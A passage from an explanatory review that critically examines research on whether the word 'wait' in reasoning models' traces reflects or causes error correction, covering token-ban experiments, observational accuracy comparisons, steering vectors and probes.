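where Q₁ and Q₃ are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the values in that trace. Only 0.5% to 5% of steps qualified. When the researchers translated the internal states at the peaks into words, they often got "So", "Hmm", "Wait", "Let" and "Okay", which they call thinking tokens.

Qian and colleagues then set the probability of these thinking tokens to zero. Accuracy on math tests dropped significantly, while banning the same number of other tokens, chosen at random, made little or no difference. They conclude that thinking tokens are crucial to reasoning.

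The control is weak because it matches the number of banned tokens but not how often they occur. Most of the more than 100,000 tokens in these models' vocabularies almost never appear in a math solution, so banning a few of those would change nothing, regardless of what the thinking tokens do. When Yu and colleagues banned ordinary words that models use regularly, accuracy often fell as well.

The thinking tokens also include "Then", "If", "Since" and "Therefore", which connect the steps of a solution even when the model expresses no doubt. In *CALM* (2026), banning connective words lowered accuracy, while banning "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" together gave the best result. Much of the harm in the study by Qian and colleagues therefore probably came from losing the connectives.

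Accuracy didn't fall steadily as Qian and colleagues banned more tokens, either, and sometimes it briefly recovered. They noticed that a model unable to write "Wait" might write "But wait" instead. "Wait" and "wait" are different tokens, so banning the capitalized word doesn't block the lowercase one.

Jiang and colleagues penalized "wait", "but", "however", "hmm" and "alternatively" in the 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On AIME 2025, penalizing all five made traces much shorter and accuracy much lower. Truncation can't explain the drop in accuracy, since shorter traces were more likely to finish. Penalizing "wait" alone shortened traces moderately and barely changed accuracy, while penalizing only "but" or only "however" raised accuracy. These differences between single words may well be noise, because the model gave one response per problem and each problem was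 worth 3.3 points. The loss from penalizing all five is large enough to take more seriously, and it fits the idea that the model can replace one marker with another until it runs out of alternatives.

### Suppressing the word only at some points

A total ban on "Wait" blocks the word whether or not the check it introduces is useful. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) targets checks that merely confirm what the model has already worked out. The words that open these checks tend to have lower probabilities than those that open other reflections, so the method bans "wait" only where its probability is below a threshold, for example 0.3. Responses became shorter with no loss of accuracy. When the ban blocked a necessary check, other words could still introduce it.

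Jiang and colleagues looked for the points where the choice of word matters. They cut traces off partway and estimated the chance of success from eight normal continuations. They then forced the next word to be either "So" or "But" and sampled four continuations for each word.

| Chance of success without forcing | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% or less | −3.0 | −5.6 | +1.1 |
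| Between 25% and 75% | +7.1 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| 75% or more | −0.1 | +0.6 | −0.9 |

*Accuracy after "So" minus accuracy after "But", in percentage points.*

The word hardly mattered when the model was already likely to succeed. It mattered more in the middle group, but the direction of the effect reversed between the two AIME tests. Each test has 30 problems, with at most three partial traces per problem. If 25 traces fell into the middle group, the difference would have a standard error of about 7 points, so the reversal could easily be chance. On MATH-500, where the figures draw on more problems, "But" did slightly better when the model was probably going wrong and "So" did better when the outcome was open, as one would expect if "But" prompts the model to change its approach.

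The PathCal method builds on this idea. At each step it adds up the probabilities of words that continue the argument, such as "So" and "Therefore", to get C. It computes a weighted sum B in the same way for words that change course, such as "But" and "Alternatively". It then intervenes in proportion to

g = 4CB / (C + B)²

apart from a tiny constant in the denominator. This is 1 when C and B are equal and close to 0 when either dominates. If B is also nearly as large as C or larger, the software raises the scores of the continuing words and lowers the others.

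On MATH-500, PathCal raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 85.6% to 87.4% and cut the average response from 1,410 tokens to 1,281. Applying the adjustment at every step shortened responses further, to 1,150 tokens, but accuracy fell back to 85.6%. This comparison suggests that timing matters more than the total number of markers. However, the gain is nine problems out of 500, with one response to each, so it needs repeating. The result is also only indirect evidence about "wait", because PathCal's word lists don't include it.

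## Accuracy when models write "wait" unprompted

Researchers can also study "wait" without inserting it, by checking whether the traces in which a model writes it are right more often than those in which it doesn't. In the earlier example of glaring and subtle errors, this kind of comparison made a word with no effect look helpful. It can also make a harmless or even useful word look harmful, because models tend to write "wait" when they are having trouble.

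Suppose a model attempts 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones, and writes "wait" on 20 of the easy ones and 80 of the hard ones. It solves 90% of the easy problems with or without the word. It solves 50% of the hard problems when it writes the word and 40% when it doesn't.

| Problems | Right with "wait" | Right without "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 of 20 (90%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Hard | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
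| All | 58 of 100 (58%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

Traces with "wait" are correct 58% of the time, compared with 80% for traces without it. Difficulty confounds this comparison, because it affects both whether the model writes the word and whether it answers correctly. Accuracy on easy problems is 90% with or without "wait", while accuracy on hard problems is 50% with it and 40% without it. Giving easy and hard problems equal weight removes the distortion, and accuracy is then 70% with the word and 65% without it.

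Comparing traces of the same problem helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of writing "wait." Suppose a model attempts one problem 100 times. In 60 attempts it has no trouble, never writes "wait," and gets 54 right (90%). In the other 40 it runs into a contradiction, writes "wait," and gets 12 right (30%). If the model would have got only four of those 40 right by continuing without "wait," then writing the word tripled the number of correct answers in those attempts.

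A fair comparison has to start from the same partial trace, as in the test proposed earlier for admissions of error. None of the observational comparisons below does this, so they could all be confounded.

### Changes of course in a million traces

The largest of these studies, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), found that models rarely changed course while reasoning, and that their answers were mostly wrong when they did. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained three small models with reinforcement learning and sampled more than a million traces from checkpoints during training. The tasks were MATH-500, cryptic crossword clues, and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars around a crowded grid.

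A trace counted as containing a "shift" if it passed two tests. First, it had to contain a phrase from a long list that includes "wait," "hold on," "actually" and "instead." Then GPT-4o had to confirm that the model had materially revised its plan, for example by rejecting an earlier idea or switching methods. Uncertain cases counted as no shift. In one trace that passed, the model was trying to minimize a sum of fractions and got infinity. It then wrote "Instead, let's consider another strategy," switched to a standard inequality and reached the right answer, 64.

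GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human labelers on 18 of 20 traces, a kappa of 0.79, but 20 traces are too few to measure agreement precisely. The labelers often disagreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.42 between pairs. Their instructions excluded small arithmetic fixes, so they would not have counted "Wait, 3 × 12 is 36, not 38" as a shift.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
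|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, math | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, math | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o, math | 2.5% | 33.8% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, math | 5.0% | 20.4% | 54.3% |

The low rates may not apply to models that reason at length. The math prompt set a hard cap of 750 tokens, and the detector read at most 4,096 characters of each trace. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy also looks far too low. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured 98.4% on the same problems for a later version of R1, which used more than 4,000 tokens per problem. A tight cap could also produce some of the negative association by itself, because a model that changes course halfway has less room to finish. (The text of the study gives much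 lower shift rates for DeepSeek-R1 than its tables do. The figures here come from the tables.)

Some of these shifts were prompted. The crossword prompt told the model to begin again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed. That may be why crosswords are the exception in the table, with higher accuracy after a shift.

### How much of the gap is difficulty?

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also pool the three tasks for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Over 723,200 traces, accuracy was 2.57% with a shift and 16.44% without. This comparison has the same flaw as the worked example. About 83% of the traces with a shift came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved, compared with 41% of the traces without one. If shifts had made no difference within any task, pooled accuracy would still have been about 5% with a shift and 16% without. The mix of tasks therefore accounts for most of the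 pooled gap.

The comparison within math is more informative. The researchers repeated it with a regression that gives each problem its own baseline and adjusts for temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks its words.

| Model | Raw gap | Gap with the problem held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −18.4 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −37.9 | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | −17.6 | −5.3 |

*Accuracy on math with a shift minus accuracy without one, in percentage points.*

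Differences between problems explain more than half of the gap for every model, and more than three quarters of it for Qwen2.5-7B. On crosswords, the apparent benefit shrank from 10.5 points to 3.3, and the remainder could be chance.

The remaining gaps on math are too large to be chance, but they don't show that shifting made answers worse. There is more reason to shift in a trace that has gone wrong than in one that is going well, even on the same problem. The regression also pools checkpoints from different stages of training, so some of the shifts may come from weaker versions of the model.

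For Qwen2.5-1.5B at lower temperatures, an appendix lists adjusted gaps close to zero, between −0.3 and −1.1 points, but these figures don't seem to be adjusted for the problem being solved. They equal the raw gap multiplied by the share of traces with a shift. At temperature zero, for instance, −23.64 × 0.01866 = −0.44.

Another check measures the marker more directly by counting any trace with a listed phrase, whether or not the plan changed. At the highest temperature, these traces were right 26.1% of the time on math, compared with 30.1% for the rest. Traces with a confirmed revision were right only 16.2% of the time. An abandoned plan appears to be a worse sign than a hesitant phrase, as expected if models drop plans mainly when those plans have failed. However, the shift rate in this check is only 0.3%, compared with 2.2% elsewhere for the same model and temperature, so the two analyses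 must have used different traces or labels.

The researchers also searched for "Aha!" moments like the one DeepSeek had described. A problem qualified if all earlier checkpoints had failed it nearly every time, with few shifts, and traces with a shift then did better than average at a later checkpoint. Such problems were very rare, and one lucky trace could be enough to qualify one. In a published example, one of eight traces contained a shift, and it was the only one marked correct. The correct answer, a sum of absolute values, is 27, but the trace gave −1/27, so the grader seems to have accepted a wrong answer.

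### Making the model reconsider

In the same study, making the model reconsider did raise accuracy. After the model answered as usual, the researchers queried it again with the same settings and added "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On math, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 32.2% to 40.6% over 320,000 pairs of answers. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right ones to wrong.

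The gain did not extend to every task or model. Accuracy rose by half a point on crosswords and stayed close to zero on Rush Hour. On math, Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.0 points, but Llama 3.1-8B lost 4.2.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report no second pass without a cue and none with a neutral one. The gain therefore can't be attributed to "Wait," or even to the suggestion that something was wrong. The cue also contains a close variant of "Let's think step by step," which raised accuracy on its own in the experiments by Kojima and colleagues. If the second pass included the first attempt, which the description leaves open, the model also had more written working to build on and a fresh allowance of tokens.

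Luck is easier to rule out as the cause of the 8-point gain. A second attempt from the same prompt, without the cue, would on average be right as often as the first, so about as many answers would get worse as would improve.

Luck does affect another of the study's conclusions, that reconsidering works best when the model is uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Accuracy rose from 19.7% to 35.1% among the 20% of first attempts with the highest entropy, and from 35.9% to 41.8% among the rest. But selecting the most uncertain first attempts partly selects unlucky ones. Even without a cue, a new attempt at the same problem would tend to be less uncertain and more often right, an effect known as regression to the mean. A second pass without a cue would have shown how much of the 15-point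 gain this explains.

The regressions on this question also give different results. One standard deviation more entropy multiplied the odds of a right second answer on math by only 1.02 when the problem and the first result were held fixed. In a smaller test with three wordings of the cue and 500 pairs of answers for each, the odds rose by a factor of 2.2 to 2.5. All three wordings described the model's reasoning as wrong or possibly wrong, so none could serve as a neutral control.

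At temperature zero, Qwen2.5-7B was right in 20.4% of first attempts with a spontaneous shift and 65.5% of those without one. The gap was nearly as large in the second attempts, which were right 25.6% of the time when the first attempt had contained a shift and 67.1% of the time when it hadn't. The researchers take this as confirmation that shifts are associated with lower accuracy. But if the model couldn't see its first attempt during the second, the earlier shift can't have caused the later failure, and the most likely explanation is that shifts happened on harder problems.

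The study concludes that shifts are symptoms of unstable reasoning and not a mechanism for self-correction. The evidence that they are symptoms is good, but this doesn't rule out self-correction, because a shift can be a response to unstable reasoning and still help.

### After the first answer

Kang and colleagues identified reflection by the answers a model proposes rather than by its wording. They studied eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters on five sets of math problems. A language model marked each line that gave a candidate answer in the reasoning traces, and the researchers defined reflection as the text between one candidate and the next. These passages often contain "wait," but don't have to. Any correction a reasoning model makes before its first candidate counts as ordinary reasoning.

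More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and typically fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Average accuracy rose by only 1.4 to 3.5 points from the first candidate answer to the final one, although the models spent 17% to 48% of their tokens after the first candidate.

The share of corrections is low partly because most first answers were already right. The chance that a wrong candidate is followed by a right one is more informative. Kang and colleagues report it only for two smaller models they trained themselves, where it was 4% to 6%.

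For one model, Qwen3-8B, they also tested what the reasoning after the first candidate answer contributes. A small detector identified that answer and stopped the reasoning there, and the model then wrote its final response.

| Test | Candidates per trace | First candidate right | Final answer right | Right when stopped at first candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 6.9 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.4% |
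| Olympiad problems | 6.1 | 72.7% | 80.3% | 76.9% |
| AMC | 5.8 | 91.6% | 92.8% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 4.3 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 77.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.7 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 65.0% |

Stopping at the first candidate answer lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on average and used 30% fewer tokens. Because this is an experiment, problem difficulty can't confound the result, but stopping early removes everything after the first candidate, not just markers such as "wait".

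On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 92.2% for first answers to 97.4% after reflection, a net correction of two thirds of the wrong first answers, but much of this gain may be measurement error. Human checkers rejected about 6% of the extracted candidates, close to the share of first candidates graded as wrong. The model also scored higher when stopped early than its first candidates did, by 2.2 points on MATH-500 and 4.2 on the Olympiad problems. On AIME it scored lower, perhaps because the detector sometimes triggered before the model had an answer.

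The table also contradicts an assumption of the worked example, since Qwen3-8B and most of the other models offered more candidate answers on easier tests. Pooling these tests could easily show that traces with more reflection are more accurate, simply because the model keeps checking problems it has already solved. The bias can run in either direction, depending on whether the measure mostly captures signs of trouble or routine checks of a finished answer.

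Training on reflective text may also make a model reflect more and score higher, with its own reflections causing little of the improvement. Kang and colleagues trained two general-purpose models on correct traces cut off after one to six candidate answers, with the same total number of tokens in each set. Models trained on six candidates scored about 4.1 points higher than those trained on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.8 of those points and later corrections for 0.3. Examples that corrected a wrong answer were no more useful for training than examples that only confirmed a right one.

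### "Wait" before and after a jump in probability

Candidate answers can't show what happens before the first one. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, therefore measured how likely a model was to give the right answer at successive points in its trace. They cut the trace off, prompted for an answer, and multiplied the probabilities of the correct digits:

P(answer) = P(d₁) × P(d₂ | d₁) × … × P(d_T | d₁, …, d_{T−1})

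In traces that end in the right answer, this probability often jumps instead of rising steadily. The researchers located the jump at the point where the average over the next four measurements most exceeded the average over the previous four. They call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall." A typical rethink begins "Wait, but actually," while a typical recall is more like "Wait, but let me double-check."

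These labels depend only on position. A "wait" that adds nothing counts as a rethink if the jump comes later, so the label isn't evidence that the model reconsidered anything.

Hwang and colleagues compared R1-32B, trained on about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, trained on about 1,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. The s1.1 model wrote about 1.5 times as many "wait"s before the jump, but a "wait" in R1-32B's traces was about four times as likely to come before a rise of more than 80 points within the next 384 tokens. They infer that the smaller dataset taught s1.1 to use the word often, but not when to use it.

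That is plausible, but the comparison needs other words as a baseline. A window of 384 tokens holds several paragraphs, and almost any word shortly before the jump would appear to lead to it. If "So" came before large rises just as often in R1-32B's traces, the difference between the two models would reflect how quickly they reach their answers. The analysis of jumps also covers only successful traces, so it omits cases where "wait" did not lead to a correct answer. In failed traces, R1-32B wrote the word more often than s1.1 did.

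Hwang and colleagues describe their analyses as correlational. They also suggest, but did not test, that budget forcing works by adding "wait"s until the count reaches an internal threshold.

### Checks that don't affect the answer

A "wait" after the jump can do little for accuracy if the model has settled on the right answer, but the check that follows might still protect it from an earlier mistake. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested this by altering individual steps. They changed the numbers in a step by up to three, stopped the trace right after it, and prompted for the result. They then compared the probability of the model's original final answer with the original step and with the altered one:

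A = P(answer | original step) − P(answer | altered step)

They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The "True-Thinking Score" averages the sizes of the two effects:

TTS = ½ × (|A_intact| + |A_altered|)

The second condition matters most for a check, because a model that uses a correct check should recover the correct answer when its earlier working contains errors.

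Many steps had almost no effect. In a revised version that covers newer models, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps on the MATH problems scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. In one example, a model calculated the side of an octagon as 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14. It then wrote, "Wait, but let me compute 10√2−10 more accurately," and got 4.14 again. Every step of this check scored below 0.005.

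Most of the low-scoring steps were ordinary calculations, so checks and steps containing "wait" are not the only ones that have little effect. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from another model's traces, it kept most of its accuracy, but deleting high-scoring steps quickly lowered it, so the low scores were not merely an artifact of the measure.

The method tests the content of a step rather than the marker, because the researchers change the numbers but leave "Wait" in place. When a step contains no numbers, they delete the whole sentence, including "Wait". They also ask for the answer immediately, so the score misses any effect that comes through later text. If "Wait, that can't be right" leads the model to redo the calculation two sentences later, the first sentence may score close to zero even though the correction depended on it. Because the score is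 based on the model's own final answer, right or wrong, a high score doesn't mean that a step improved accuracy.

### A warning sign is not a cause

A marker can help predict whether an answer is right even if it has no effect on that answer. Hwang and colleagues measured the probability of various words at the start of a paragraph, using 230 questions from AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500. For R1-32B, the probability of "wait" averaged 15.4% in correct traces and 25.8% in incorrect ones. "Alternatively" was also more likely in incorrect traces, and "Therefore" in correct ones.

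This makes "wait" a weak warning sign. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, odds of 4 to 1, and treat the two averages as the chances that a random paragraph opens with the word. Seeing "wait" there multiplies the odds by 15.4 / 25.8, or about 0.6. The new odds are 2.4 to 1, so the answer is still right about 71% of the time.

To use more of this information, the researchers scored each response by adding up the probabilities of words linked to correct answers and subtracting those of words linked to incorrect ones. They sampled 32 responses to each AIME 2024 problem, dropped the lowest-scoring fifth, and took a vote among the rest.

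| Model | Average single response | Vote among all responses | Vote after dropping low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-32B | 50.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.7% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| s1.1-32B | 43.3% | 53.3% | 56.7% |

Most of the improvement came from voting. Dropping the low scores helped R1-32B solve no more problems, QwQ-32B solve two more and s1.1-32B solve one more. Even these small gains may be overstated, because the researchers chose the words using traces that included the same 30 problems.

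The score only requires "wait" to correlate with accuracy. Similarly, people who take cough medicine cough more than people who don't, and they would do so whether the medicine was useless, mildly harmful or fairly effective. In the worked example, expected accuracy is 69% for all traces and 58% for those containing "wait". This prediction is correct even though the word makes no difference on easy problems and goes with better results on hard ones.

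Banning words linked to errors should raise accuracy if those words cause the errors. Hwang and colleagues banned such words on the same three benchmarks. When they banned "Wait," "Alternatively," "But," "In" and "If" for R1-32B, its average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3%. Banning the words linked to correct answers lowered it only to 80.2%. Banning QwQ-32B's error-linked words also lowered its accuracy, from 74.7% to 70.1%, although that list included "The" and not "Wait." Accuracy for s1.1-32B rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.2%.

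Like the broad bans in earlier studies, these bans remove more than expressions of doubt, since the model also can't write "If" or "In". The drop for R1-32B therefore doesn't show that "wait" was correcting errors, but it does show that banning words that are more common in wrong answers doesn't necessarily improve the answers.

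## What inside the model precedes "wait"

Difficulty alone could explain why "wait" is more common in incorrect traces. To test whether errors themselves make models write it, Kou and colleagues took correct working and made a copy with one arithmetic error. A model continued both versions, and a program checked whether a marker appeared within two sentences. The two versions are otherwise identical, so any difference beyond chance in how often markers appear must come from the error.

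### "Wait" as an alarm

The hit rate is the share of faulty versions that the model follows with "wait", and the false-alarm rate is the same share for correct versions. A model that wrote the word after every step would have a hit rate of 100%, so the hit rate means little by itself. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a sensitivity, d′, and a criterion, c:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

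c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity is 0 if the word is equally common after correct and faulty steps, and grows as the difference between the two rates increases. The criterion is lower when the model writes the word more often overall.

At the last OLMo-3 RL-Zero checkpoint, "wait" followed 73.7% of the faulty versions and 25.4% of the correct ones:

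d′ = 0.63 − (−0.66) = 1.29

c = −½ × [0.63 + (−0.66)] ≈ 0.01

In the base model the rates were 47.1% and 19.9%, which gives a d′ of 0.77 and a c of 0.46. Errors therefore already made the base model write "wait" more often, and reinforcement learning strengthened this effect. Kou and colleagues had predicted that the word would lose its link to errors, with more false alarms and no gain in sensitivity. In the Think models, which had first learned from reasoning traces, reinforcement learning changed sensitivity much less. When any marker is counted, d′ rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter model and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32-billion-parameter model.

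A hit rate of 73.7% does not mean that 73.7% of "wait"s follow an error. If 10% of steps contain an error, then

P(error | "wait") = (0.1 × 0.737) / (0.1 × 0.737 + 0.9 × 0.254) ≈ 24%

About three in four "wait"s would follow a correct step. The word is still informative, because 24% of the steps before a "wait" would contain an error, compared with 10% of all steps and about 4% of steps not followed by one. The same calculation for the base model gives 21% instead of 24%, so a single "wait" became only slightly better evidence of an error, despite the large rise in d′.

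Some of these false alarms may be useful checks, but others add nothing, such as "Wait, 2 is 2/1" in an unaltered trace from the last checkpoint.

The test covers only planted arithmetic errors. It also can't show that the model detected the error before writing anything, because the model could redo the calculation within two sentences. It might write "3 × 12 is 36" after a step that gave 38, and only then "Wait, I had 38." The model would then be responding to a conflict already visible in the text.

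### Features that raise or lower the chance of "wait"

Researchers look for signals that precede "wait" in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token and updates layer by layer. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from the activations, such as whether an answer is right. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model writes, to make some behavior more or less common. In activation patching, researchers replace activations from one run with those from another to see how the output changes.

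Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They broke its activations at one layer into 32,768 features, using a small network that describes the model and its base version with a shared set of features. For each feature they estimated

m = P("wait") − P("wait" | do(feature = 0))

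at the token just before the word. A positive m means that the feature raises the probability of "wait". They kept the 50 features with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, and steered with each of them on one problem, which asked for three primes that add up to 100.

Strengthening the features that promote "wait" often produced degenerate text such as "WaitWait...". Troitskii and colleagues suspect that these features help produce the word itself and may not trigger any particular kind of reasoning. Strengthening the features that suppress "wait" delayed the word, and depending on the feature, the model went back to its initial approach, expressed uncertainty or wrapped up its answer.

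They then steered with four of the features on 100 MATH-500 problems. Accuracy was 81% without steering and between 79% and 84% with the three features that suppress "wait". With the one that promotes it, accuracy fell to 61% and responses became 45% longer. Steering the model towards "wait" therefore doesn't necessarily help. However, they didn't test a random feature for comparison, so the drop may come from disturbing the activations and have little to do with "wait".

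### A vector for self-reflection

*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the token just before "wait" with activations at identical tokens, such as full stops, that no reflection followed within 100 tokens. The two groups separated clearly, both in a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and in its base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. This difference doesn't show that either model had registered an error, because activations determine the next token and so have to differ between "wait" and other words.

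The base model reflected in only 0.6% of its own responses, but it did so 18.6% of the time when given the reasoning model's trace up to the point just before "wait". Something in the preceding text evidently makes reflection more likely, even in a model not trained on reasoning traces.

The difference between the averages of the two groups is their self-reflection vector, v. They changed the activations h according to

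h′ = h + αv⟨h, v⟩

where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how strongly v is already present. With a positive α, this amplifies whatever is there, so it pushes toward reflection only if ⟨h, v⟩ is positive.

| Model | No intervention | "wait" added at the end | Vector amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1.5B | 84.1% (4,755) | 85.5% (10,122) | 87.4% (9,458) |
| R1 7B | 92.7% (3,585) | 93.1% (7,111) | 93.5% (8,959) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.5% (1,515) | 29.6% (3,993) | 36.9% (1,836) |
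| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.8% (1,294) | 46.0% (3,986) | 56.8% (2,671) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 44.0% (1,613) | 40.1% (3,771) | 57.7% (2,887) |

*Accuracy on MATH-500, with average response length in tokens. The R1 models learned from DeepSeek-R1's output.*

Amplifying the vector raised scores more than adding "wait" did for every model, and the three models without reasoning training also gave shorter responses. But those three models' scores depend heavily on formatting. Kou and colleagues measured scores between 13.2% and 61.6% for the base model Qwen2.5-7B on the same test, depending on which training recipe's setup they used. A gain of 12 points could easily come from clearer or more complete answers, with little contribution from reflection. The R1 models, which already reflect regularly, gained only 0.8 to 3.3 points.

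### A signal several words earlier

Measuring activations further back in the text avoids the problem of looking right before "wait". In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied the same Llama-based reasoning model as Troitskii and colleagues. They averaged activations from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before the model changed course, usually near the start of the previous sentence, and subtracted the overall average.

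Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A direction computed from the base model's activations on the same text worked about equally well. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But adding either one to the base model's activations did not make that model backtrack.

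Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already has an internal representation that training on reasoning traces later connects to changing course. Kou and colleagues found that inserting "Wait," changes what some base models write next. Training may therefore mostly teach a model to produce the word from an internal state, with the response to the word already present before training. This interpretation is tentative because the results come from different models.

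The effect appears specific to this direction, since adding the average activation, or directions taken from other kinds of reasoning step, did much less. The direction doesn't favor the word "wait" when translated directly into output probabilities, so it must work through later layers. But random noise also made the word slightly more common, so "wait" can follow from a disturbance unrelated to any error.

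Ward and colleagues looked into whether the direction represents uncertainty but found no clear answer, and its meaning remains unknown. The direction can cause the model to change course, but it is a poor detector of that behavior. It is present through much of the trace, including places where the model doesn't change course, and is sometimes absent where it does.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, started from the concept of being on the right track rather than from a word. They generated 300 conversations in which a model guesses a hidden rule, such as "include a dash," and receives +1 or −1 after each guess. To find a direction for the concept, they subtracted Qwen3-8B's activations before it satisfied the rule from its activations afterward.

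This direction was built without mathematical content or the word "wait", but on AIME problems the activations dropped along it just before phrases such as "Wait" and "Actually". Such phrases appeared in more of the model's traces when it was steered downward along the direction, and in fewer when it was steered upward. This is the best evidence here that the word at least partly reflects something already represented inside the model.

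The internal signal that precedes "wait" seems closer to low confidence than to recognition of an actual error. The direction also tracks whether the model will call its answer correct. Activations along it can change for irrelevant reasons too. After training that rewarded models for choosing an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", activations rose at that word, and using the word in variable names made the models comment their code less.

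### From the prompt to "Wait", layer by layer

The word can also become more likely without any sign of trouble. Du, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, traced how a request for more or less detail affects it. They applied the model's final output step to earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, to see which words the activations favor at each stage. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, they found three stages:

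| Layers | Words that the activations favor |
|---|---|
| 8 to 15 | "detailed" or "concise", when comparing prompts that ask for more or less detail |
| 16 to 21 | "but" and "however", or "so" and "therefore" |
| 22 to 27 | "Wait", "Hmm" and similar words |

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had the same sequence in its layers. Adding "Be detailed" to the prompt, or steering the early layers toward detail, shifted probability from "so" toward "but" in the middle layers and made "Wait" more likely in the last layers. Asking for brevity had the opposite effect.

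Du and colleagues describe this as a causal chain. The changes at the start clearly cause the changes at the end, but the role of the middle stage is less certain. To establish that role, they would have to hold the balance between "but" and "so" fixed and show that the request for detail no longer affects "Wait". Their list of turning words also includes "Wait" itself, which they note accounts for much of the list's probability in the last layers.

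Nothing in this experiment involves a mistake. A model can write "wait" because it generally tends to be thorough, which is a plausible source of the false alarms in the test by Kou and colleagues.

### Errors that the model registers but doesn't report

In the opposite case, activations predict an error and the text gives no hint of it. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-3B had to calculate how much milk 52 cows produce in a week if each gives five liters a day. The model correctly calculated 260 liters a day, but then multiplied by 30 instead of 7 and rated its confidence at 5 out of 5. A probe on its activations estimated a 93% probability of an error.

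Yuan and colleagues trained the probe on 100 MATH-500 problems. It reads the activations h at the last token of a trace and computes

p(error) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes the result between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. On 200 other problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.95. This is the chance that it gives a random wrong trace a higher error score than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.67.

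The 0.95 score is the best case. On new problems, the probes for four other models scored between 0.72 and 0.85. Some high scores may also come from detecting unfinished responses rather than errors. Qwen2.5-72B had the highest AUROC in cross-validation, 0.98, but it solved only 33% of the problems, about half as many as the 14-billion-parameter version. The limits of 512 or 1,024 tokens may have cut off many of its responses, which a probe at the last token could detect.

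Difficulty matters too. The probe had an AUROC of 0.79 after only the first step, often before there was an error to detect, so it must partly predict which problems the model will fail. To control for this, Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong traces of the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average scores differed by 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normal with equal spread, that corresponds to

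AUROC = Φ(0.55 / √2) ≈ 0.65

where Φ is the inverse of z. The probe therefore detects something about the individual trace, but much less than 0.95 suggests. For the one reasoning model they tested, they found no clear difference on the same problem, although only 14 problems had both right and wrong traces.

They then tried to use the signal to correct errors:

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
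|---|---|---|
| Steering along the error direction, five strengths | 53% → 47% to 56% | 60% → 60% to 64% |
| Choosing the attempt with the lowest error score out of 12, instead of a random one | 56% → 62% | 72% → 70% |
| Asking the model to review every answer | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Patching in activations from a correct trace | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |
| Patching in an equal blend of both traces | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |

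*Accuracy without and with each intervention. The last two rows use only problems with both right and wrong traces.*

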